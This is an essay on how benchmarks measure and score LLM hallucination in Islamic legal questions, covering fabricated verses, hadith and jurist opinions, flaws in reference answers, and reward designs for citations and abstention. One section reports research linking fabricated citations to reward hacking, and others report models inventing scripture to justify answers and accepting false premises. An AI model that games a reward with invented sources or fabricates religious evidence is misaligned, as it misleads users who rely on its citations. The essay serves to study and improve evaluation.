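There is more evidence on Islamic law. *IslamicLegalBench* has 718 questions based on 38 legal texts from seven schools: the four main Sunni schools, the Zahiris, and the Zaydi and Twelver schools of Shi'i law. A specialist in Islamic law read the texts and wrote 271 questions with answers, which the team used to make the larger set. The questions are in English and cover 13 tasks, from naming a book's author to explaining the reason for a ruling.

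Elmahjub and colleagues tested nine models that were current in the second half of 2025. For many questions, they gave the models a book's title, author and page number, but not its text. The models could not search for the text, so they had to answer from memory. OpenAI's o3 then compared each answer with the reference answer.

| Verdict | Does it count as a hallucination? |
|---|---|
| Incorrect | Always |
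| Partly correct | Only if the answer contains something invented or wrongly sourced |
| Correct | Never |
| Refused to answer | Never |

Elmahjub and colleagues define hallucination as a wrong or partly correct answer with invented content that is absent from the reference answer or conflicts with it. In practice, the rule extends beyond invention to answers that put a real book in the wrong century or miss the essential point of the question.

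The rule can also miss an invented opinion. An answer with all the essential elements counts as correct even if it contains minor mistakes that don't affect them. Suppose a model states a ruling correctly but adds the invented claim that "some early jurists of Damascus disagreed". The judge could treat the claim as an irrelevant detail, and the answer would not count as a hallucination.

### The different figures for the best model

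The paper gives several hallucination rates for its leading models, partly because the team asked the questions both with and without a few sample questions and answers in the prompt.

| Model | Sample answers in the prompt? | Correct | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 | Yes | 67.65% | 21.25% |
| GPT-5 | No | 65.42% | 20.53% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Yes | 65.63% | 19.18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | No | 65.32% | 23.33% |

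The headline figure of 21.25% is for GPT-5, which gave the most correct answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest hallucination rate, 19.18%. Both figures come from the version with sample answers.

These percentages are averages of the 13 task scores, so a task with five questions counts as much as one with 267. If every question counted equally, the hallucination rates calculated from the published results would be about 17% for GPT-5 and about 15% for Claude. These lower rates are not necessarily better measures. In the task with 267 questions, models only have to say whether a certain book covers a certain topic, and the correct answer appears to be "yes" nearly every time, so a model that always said yes would do very well. Llama 3.1 8B, the least accurate of the nine models overall, got 97.75% of these questions right.

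The published figures also don't always match the scoring rule. When GPT-5 was given sample answers and asked to match cases to legal maxims, it got four out of 17 wrong. Under that rule, all four should count as hallucinations, but the reported rate corresponds to only one.

### A true condition marked as invented

Elmahjub and colleagues illustrate fabrication with a question about *salam*, a sale in which the buyer pays now for goods that the seller delivers later. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the conditions that Abu Hanifa set, according to a manual by the eleventh-century Hanafi jurist al-Quduri. The reference answer lists six. Claude included two others, that the goods must be available and that the contract must specify the place of delivery. The judge marked both as hallucinated.

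However, both conditions are in al-Quduri's book. In its standard text, he gives seven conditions from Abu Hanifa, not six. The seventh is to name the place of delivery if the goods are costly to transport. In the same chapter, al-Quduri also requires the goods to be available from the time of the contract until delivery is due. Claude's answer left out some details but did not invent these two conditions. The reference answer was incomplete, and the judge treated what was missing from it as false.

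The list of source texts has errors too. It includes the Zaydi work *Sharh al-Tajrid* twice, under two authors who supposedly died in 1437 and 1645. The actual author, Ahmad ibn al-Husayn al-Haruni, died in 1020. If the questions about authors and dates use these entries, a model could lose marks for giving the correct century.

Two specialists in Islamic law independently scored 140 of the models' answers. They had good agreement on whether an answer contained a hallucination, with a kappa of 0.72. But they used the same scoring rules as o3, which make the reference answer the only basis for finding a hallucination. Their agreement shows that people can apply the rules consistently, though it would not reveal a missing seventh condition.

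Nobody knows how many of the 718 reference answers have similar gaps. Gaben and colleagues' audit of their own test suggests that such faults are common enough to look for. Their experts reviewed 462 questions that had produced suspicious results and corrected 112 of them, including 78 reference answers.

### Which jurists does the book mention?

One task in *IslamicLegalBench* comes close to testing for invented opinions. The task has 83 questions on whether the author of a particular book mentions another jurist's view on a topic and, if so, whose. The models did badly, as these results and sample answers show.

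| Model | Correct | Hallucinated | Refused |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 | 47% | 41% | 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37% | 42% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 35% | 24% | 27% |
| Grok-4 | 35% | 47% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19% | 64% | 0% |

The remaining answers were partly correct and contained nothing the judge considered invented. GPT-5 answered the most questions correctly, but Claude hallucinated far less because it refused about a quarter of the questions. Refusing was often sensible, since few scholars could say from memory whom al-Shaybani mentions on a given page, and the team had deliberately favoured texts that are less common online.

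An answer can count as a hallucination if it names the wrong jurist, misstates the right jurist's view, or says "no" when the book records a disagreement. The last error omits a real dissent rather than inventing one, so GPT-5's 41% isn't necessarily the share of answers in which it made up a jurist's opinion.

Neither this test nor *IslamicTurathBench* counts invented dissent separately. Gaben and colleagues give each open answer a single score from 0 to 1, deducting more for more serious errors. An invented dissenter might lower the score, but a reader could not tell whether the model lost marks for that or for leaving something out.

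### Questions that assume something false

Users sometimes supply the false attribution themselves. Elmahjub and colleagues included 51 false-premise questions to see whether models would correct such errors. Fifteen name the wrong school for a book, 15 the wrong author and 15 the wrong period. The other six misstate legal conditions.

One question is about how the organisation of *Bada'i' al-Sana'i'*, described there as a major Maliki work, reflects Maliki methods. The book is Hanafi, and a good answer should begin by saying so, but weaker models described its supposed Maliki features instead. Another question is about what happens if only three of the four male witnesses supposedly needed for a marriage attend. The source requires two men, or one man and two women.

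| Model | False premises accepted without sample answers (of 51) | With sample answers (of 51) |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 41 | 44 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38 | 37 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 26 | 31 |
| Qwen3 235B | 20 | 24 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 23 | 21 |
| Grok-4 | 6 | 13 |
| GPT-5 | 9 | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 | 4 |

The worst result, 44 out of 51, is the 86.27% in the paper's abstract. The abstract also says that six of the nine models accepted more than 40% of the false premises, but in the detailed results only five did so with sample answers and only four without them. Even so, the models differed greatly, and Claude and Gemini corrected more than 90% of the premises when they had sample answers.

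Sample answers raised the average acceptance rate from 37.25% to 40.74%, a net increase of 16 accepted premises out of 459 across nine models. Grok-4 alone accepted seven more. Four models accepted fewer or the same number, so it is too early to conclude that sample answers generally make models more likely to accept false premises.

Models that accepted more false premises also scored lower overall, with a strong correlation of −0.87. Part of this correlation is built into the calculation, because the false-premise questions also count towards the task scores and therefore towards the overall score.

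The error about salam carries over to one false-premise question. The question's premise is that Abu Hanifa required exactly eight conditions, and the reference answer corrects this to exactly six. A model that corrected it to seven would agree with al-Quduri but contradict the reference answer.

None of the four types of question asks a model to explain a disagreement that never happened. An evaluator could add some that do, such as "Why did al-Nawawi forbid combining prayers in rain?" Al-Nawawi permits it in his surviving books, so any model that explained his reasons for forbidding it would be making them up. "Why did the early jurists of Damascus require residents to repeat the prayer?" would work less well, because nobody can be certain that none of them did. To learn how often models invent dissent without such prompting, an evaluator would have to ask ordinary questions and look up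 every dissenter named in the answers.

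## How to score and train on answers that are partly true and partly invented

After looking up every quotation and jurist in an answer, an evaluator has to turn the results into a score, which developers use to compare and train models. If the scoring is careless, an answer with a made-up verse can score higher than one in which every source is real.

### Two answers about a mother's share

A man dies and leaves his mother, his father and four half-sisters on his mother's side. The father excludes the sisters, so only the parents inherit. Quran 4:11 gives the mother a third if the man had no children, but a sixth if he had siblings. Most jurists count the sisters even though they inherit nothing, and give the mother a sixth. Ibn Taymiyya did not count them and gave her a third.

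The two answers below are invented for illustration, and the verse in the second is false.

> **Made-up minority answer.** In Ibn Taymiyya's view, the mother gets a third and the father two-thirds. He held that siblings reduce a mother's share only if they themselves inherit. Al-Ba'li records this in *al-Ikhtiyarat al-Fiqhiyya*, his collection of Ibn Taymiyya's opinions. Most jurists disagree.

> **Made-up majority answer.** The mother gets a sixth and the father five-sixths. The Qur'an says (4:11): "Siblings reduce the mother's share even when they inherit nothing." The jurist Abu Salim al-Dimashqi called this the soundest view.

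| Scoring method | Minority answer | Majority answer |
|---|---:|---:|
| Final ruling, compared with the majority ruling | 0 | 1 |
| One label for the whole answer, with the majority ruling as the reference | 0 | 0 |
| One label, accepting any correctly attributed ruling | 1 | 0 |
| Claim by claim | 4 of 4 true | 1 of 3 true |

Only the first method scores the answer with the invented verse higher. A single label catches the invention if false evidence alone makes an answer faulty, as in HalluTruthQA. But if the reference contains only the majority ruling, a real opinion of Ibn Taymiyya's gets the same label as a false verse.

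Scoring each claim distinguishes the two answers most clearly, but a simple percentage is easy to inflate. If the majority answer added seven true but irrelevant sentences about the Qur'an, eight of its ten claims would be true and it would score 80%. An evaluator can prevent this by counting only relevant claims and reporting the number of invented sources separately.

### Invented evidence for correct inheritance answers

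Real models have given answers like the one with the made-up majority. Bouchekif, Rashwani and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Large Language Models on Islamic Legal Reasoning*, gave seven models 1,000 multiple-choice questions about inheritance and asked them to justify each choice. OpenAI's o3 chose the right option 93.4% of the time and Gemini 2.5 90.6%, while LLaMA 3, Fanar, Mistral and ALLaM all scored below 50%.

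The researchers often found invented verses in the open models' justifications. LLaMA quoted a supposed verse giving women "a quarter of what they earned" and credited it to the chapter *al-Nisa'*. The chapter does mention what women have earned (4:32) and a quarter share for widows (4:12), but no verse combines them. Fanar used a false version of 4:11 to argue that an only son excludes the dead man's mother from inheriting, when the real verse gives her a sixth.

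These inventions supported wrong answers, so grading only the final answers would at least have marked them wrong. The researchers also read the justifications for 40 correct answers. In one, LLaMA correctly answered that a full brother inherits from what remains after the fixed shares. As evidence, it cited a nonexistent hadith in which the Prophet supposedly said that the full brother inherits the inheritance of the full brother.

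They found basic errors in 27.5% of ALLaM's justifications for correct answers, 32.5% of Fanar's and 47% of LLaMA's, but none in Gemini's. These percentages include misread questions and misapplied rules as well as false evidence, so they do not measure how often a model supported a correct answer with an invented verse. The sample is also small, and 47% of 40 answers is not a whole number.

The questions came from QIAS 2025, whose multiple-choice score depends only on the option chosen, not on the reasoning behind it. QIAS 2026 (2025) points out this limitation and asks entrants to show their reasoning.

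*MAWARITH* (Bouchekif, Gaben and colleagues, 2026), a set of 12,500 inheritance problems, scores a model's reasoning in stages. Identifying the heirs, assigning their shares and dividing the estate each count for 30% of the score. The remaining 10% is for determining whether the shares need scaling up or down to fit the estate. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.901 out of 1, and the best open model, Qwen3-32B, scored 0.437. The stage scores show where a model went wrong, but none of the stages checks quotations.

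The reference answers also follow the majority opinion. Under the published formula, the made-up majority answer would score 1.00 if the model entered its shares in the required form. The minority answer would score 0.30, all of it for naming the right heirs. Bouchekif and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a model gave the mother a third after quoting verse 4:11 without its clause about siblings. They were right that the model had missed the clause, but a model that explained Ibn Taymiyya's argument would get the same score.

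### What a model would learn from each score

Nobody seems to have published a comparison of religious chatbots trained on these different scores, so what follows is reasoning. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a question, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

If the score depends only on the final ruling, the model learns to give the majority ruling. Training then discourages the model from mentioning Ibn Taymiyya, at least as the basis for its answer, but not from inventing verses, because the majority ruling scores 1 with or without them.

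Using one label for the whole answer discourages false evidence, but the safest way for the model to avoid false evidence is to give none. "The mother gets a sixth", with no evidence, would score 1. Under the most common training methods, the model also learns nothing from comparing a group of answers that all score the same, as the two made-up answers do with a majority-only reference.

Scoring each claim gives a more precise signal, because the model can keep the true ruling and drop the false verse. But the labels have to be accurate. If they marked another school's ruling as false, as labels like Ziani's might, they would teach the model to avoid that ruling more efficiently than a vague score would.

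A score could also reward invention directly if the person or program giving it gives higher marks to answers that cite sources but doesn't check those sources. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) provides some evidence of this from American case law, science and medicine. Reward hacking means that a model does well on a measure while doing worse at what the measure is supposed to capture.

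Naboulsi put 900 questions to twelve versions of open models, some with only basic training and others further trained to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. The rate of fabricated citations was 4.8% before the further training and 56.7% after it. Asking for citations sharply raised the rate in the further-trained models but not in the basic ones. Asking for a longer answer had a smaller effect. This supports the suspicion that IslamicEval's instruction to cite evidence increased the number of false quotations it found.

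He then built a scorer that used only surface features of the citations, not whether the cited works existed. It rated the further-trained models' answers higher 86% of the time, mainly because they contained more citations. Training a model on such a scorer would presumably make it produce more citations, real or invented.

But Naboulsi doesn't claim to prove that rewards cause fabrication. He never changed the reward during training, and the models may just have learned to do as they were told when asked for sources. He also predicted that fabrication would rise most where it was most tempting, and it did not. Only one person labelled the answers used to check his automated judge. The judge sometimes failed to find real works, so the measured fabrication rates may be too high.

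### Rewarding citations that someone has checked

An obvious remedy is to reward a citation only after checking it. Sim, Pala and colleagues (2025) did this in *Lessons from Training Grounded LLMs with Verifiable Rewards*, using general questions that each came with a set of documents. Their program checks whether a statement contains the reference answer and whether the cited document supports the statement.

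| Statement | Citation | Reward |
|---|---|---:|
| Correct | Correct | 1.0 |
| Correct | None | 0.5 |
| Correct | Wrong | 0 |
| Wrong | Any or none | 0 |

With this reward, a false citation scores worse than no citation if the statement is correct, but adds no penalty if the statement is wrong. If each made-up inheritance answer were a single statement and the reference answer were a sixth, both would get zero. The majority answer would lose its half point for the invented verse, and the minority answer would get no credit for its real source because its ruling doesn't match the reference.

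In a second stage, the researchers also rewarded models for declining when the documents contained no answer. Training raised the overall score for correctness, citations and refusals by an average of 11.5 points for models that reason before answering and 7.0 points for the others. But on one set of questions, a small Qwen model's score for correct answers fell from 62.5 to 51.25. A Llama model that had answered almost nothing began to answer everything, including questions it should have declined.

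*DR Tulu* (2025) describes a reward with two checks. The first measures the share of citations that lead to a real passage in the material the system has collected. In the second, a language model judges whether the cited passages support each claim fully, partly or not at all. An invented verse would fail the first check, and a real verse about something else would fail the second. But a claim that needs no citation gets full marks for support, so a model might still gain by padding its answer with such claims.

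*ATTRICITE* (2026) uses a stricter design. Its small model reads a passage with a missing citation, searches for papers and has to choose one from the results, so it can't make up a paper, though it can choose the wrong one. It gets a reward only if it chooses the right one. A developer could train a hadith assistant in the same way, using hadith collections instead of papers.

All these rewards depend on what the library contains. A checker with only the Qur'an and the six hadith collections would treat al-Ba'li's book as a false source, and the model would learn not to cite it. Building a library that covers the smaller schools and lesser-known jurists is expensive, but without one, training could suppress real opinions along with invented ones.

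### IslamicFaithQA and the value of searching

Retrieval addresses the problem when the model answers rather than during training. Bhatia, Mubarak and colleagues (2026), in *From RAG to Agentic RAG for Faithful Islamic Question Answering*, tested it with IslamicFaithQA, a set of 3,810 short questions in Arabic and English, about a quarter of them on inheritance. A language model compares each answer with one reference answer and labels it correct, incorrect or not attempted. The third label lets an evaluator distinguish a model that declines to answer from one that invents an answer.

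The researchers trained some of the models on 25,000 worked answers and then used reinforcement learning with 5,000 more examples. A larger model provided the reward by rating each answer's accuracy, clarity, completeness and appropriateness. They then gave the models a searchable Qur'an divided into 6,236 verses. In the simple version, called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program found five verses and passed them to the model. In the "agentic" version, the model could search repeatedly, read particular verses and revise its answer.

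| Set-up, each added to the training above it | Qwen3-4B: correct | Fanar-2-27B: correct |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original model | 21.85% | 48.65% |
| Training on worked answers | 30.55% | Not tested |
| Reinforcement learning | 30.83% | Not tested |
| One search | 38.85% | 51.50% |
| Repeated searches instead of one | 48.90% | 57.30% |

Searching helped the small Qwen model much more than reinforcement learning did. With repeated searches, it did about as well as the original Fanar model, which is almost seven times its size. Reinforcement learning added less than two points for each of the three models trained with it.

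Repeated searches can improve an answer. For example, asked when the time for the dawn prayer begins, Qwen with one search said "dawn, i.e., sunrise time", which is wrong because the time for that prayer ends at sunrise. With repeated searches, it correctly answered "true dawn" and cited verse 2:187, which tells people who are fasting to stop eating when dawn becomes distinct from night.

These results are better evidence that searching produces correct answers than that it prevents inventions. Of the 36 questions that the model got right only with repeated searches, it had declined to answer 24 and answered 12 wrongly with a single search. That count leaves out any questions it got right only with a single search. Answers are labeled by whether they match the reference answer, so one that reached the right conclusion with an invented hadith could still count as correct.

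The grader is another source of doubt. On 200 answers, it agreed with people 79% of the time, and the people agreed with each other only moderately, with a kappa of 0.51. Repeated searching also took longer, at 3.45 seconds per answer instead of 0.52, and used three times as many tokens. Most users would probably wait three seconds for a religious ruling, but a charity running a free service might struggle to afford the extra computing.

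The more important problem for minority views is that the model can search only a limited library. The library includes verse 4:11 but not Ibn Taymiyya's interpretation of it. Bhatia and colleagues acknowledge that their approach disadvantages questions about hadith and law, and that a single reference answer doesn't suit disputed questions. They also warn of "citation laundering", in which a real source lends credibility to a claim it doesn't support.

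### Letting a system hold back a doubtful quotation

Sometimes no search settles the matter, and the best answer is to say nothing. Ordinary scoring discourages this. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *I-CALM* that a test giving one point for a right answer and nothing otherwise rewards guessing over admitting uncertainty.

Suppose instead that a wrong answer costs *c* points and declining costs nothing. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, answering gains it *p* − *c*(1 − *p*) points on average. It should therefore answer only when

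p > c / (1 + c)

If a mistake loses one point, the model should answer when it is more than 50% sure, and if a mistake loses nine points, when it is more than 90% sure. This works only if the model can judge how likely it is to be right. Telling models to decline when in doubt gave erratic results in the FiqhQA tests. On *IslamicLegalBench*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined only 3.66% of questions overall, far fewer than it got wrong.

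In a paper for the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, Rushdi and colleagues rely on disagreement between models instead. They worked on IslamicEval's task of correcting false quotations, where the best entry barely beat a system that never offered a correction.

For each quotation, the researchers collected seven outputs, some already public and some from their own runs of other models. If five of the seven agree, the disagreement is two out of seven, or about 0.29. Their system answers only when the disagreement is low. It needs no retraining, so a developer could add it to an existing checker.

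To decide what counts as low, they used a calibration set of quotations for which they knew the correct answers. With a strict threshold, the system answers little but makes few mistakes, and a looser one lets more answers through. They wanted to be confident that the true error rate at their chosen threshold was acceptable, and not just a lucky result on a small sample.

The Clopper-Pearson bound gives that confidence. It is the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with the number of errors observed. Suppose the system answers 50 calibration cases and gets them all right. If its true error rate were *p*, the chance of this would be (1 − *p*)⁵⁰. Setting that chance to 5% gives

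p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058

If 50 out of 50 answers are correct, we can claim with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 5.8%, but not that it is zero.

Trying several thresholds and keeping the best makes a lucky result more likely. The usual correction, called a union bound, divides the permitted 5% risk by the number of thresholds. These figures are illustrations rather than results from the paper:

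| Errors in 50 answered cases | Upper bound with one threshold | Upper bound after trying ten |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 5.8% | 10.1% |
| 1 | 9.1% | 13.9% |
| 3 | 14.8% | 20.3% |

On IslamicEval's development data, the system left 44% of the quotations undecided and judged about 94% of the rest correctly. Out of 100 quotations, it would get about 53 right and three wrong. The contest's winner, which had to judge every quotation, got about 68 out of 100 right, but on different data. Because the labels for the test set aren't public, Rushdi and colleagues treat the contest scores only as reference points.

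A mosque that runs a chatbot might well accept this trade-off, since it can send the 44 undecided quotations to a person or leave them out. But the 94% may overstate how well the system restores real texts, because most false quotations in this task have no original, and seven models can easily agree on that. Models that learned the same popular misquotation will also agree, and the system will accept the mistake.

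The guarantee applies only to quotations similar to those in the calibration set. A developer who calibrated on the small models in the 2025 data would need to recalibrate before checking a leading model's answers. *COIN* uses the same kind of bound for general questions and lets the user set the allowed error rate, but it also depends on suitable calibration data.

### The cost to real minority opinions

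A cautious model is most likely to leave out opinions that few books mention, because it knows them less well. Suppose a model can recall ten minority opinions and each has a 70% chance of being real. If it has to be 90% sure of an opinion before including it, it will omit all ten. This prevents about three false attributions but also withholds about seven real opinions.

A vote among models could have the same effect. If two of seven models give Ibn Taymiyya's view of the mother's share and the other five give only the majority ruling, a system that requires broad agreement will either decline to answer or report only the majority ruling. Rushdi and colleagues tested quotations, not legal opinions, so nobody has measured how large this loss would be.

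Models already lean towards the majority without such filters. *Assessing Large Language Models on Islamic Legal Reasoning* reports that all the models defaulted to the majority opinion on disputed inheritance questions. Its example is whether a mother may favour one of her children in inheritance. The researchers wanted the answer to mention Ahmad ibn Hanbal's view that a parent may, while alive, give more to a poor or sick child. That view concerns gifts rather than inheritance, so omitting it is a mild fault, but a parent of a disabled child would probably want to know it.

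Evaluators can reduce the loss by accepting several correctly attributed answers to a disputed question, which Bhatia and colleagues leave for future work. Scholars from different schools would have to list the acceptable answers, and any real opinion they left out would still be marked wrong, as al-Quduri's seventh condition was. A grader could instead send an unlisted opinion to a specialist if it has a traceable source.

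Developers can also let the model hold back one claim instead of the whole answer. In the inheritance case, it could give the majority ruling, quote verse 4:11 accurately, leave out any scholar it can't trace, and name the books it searched for other opinions.
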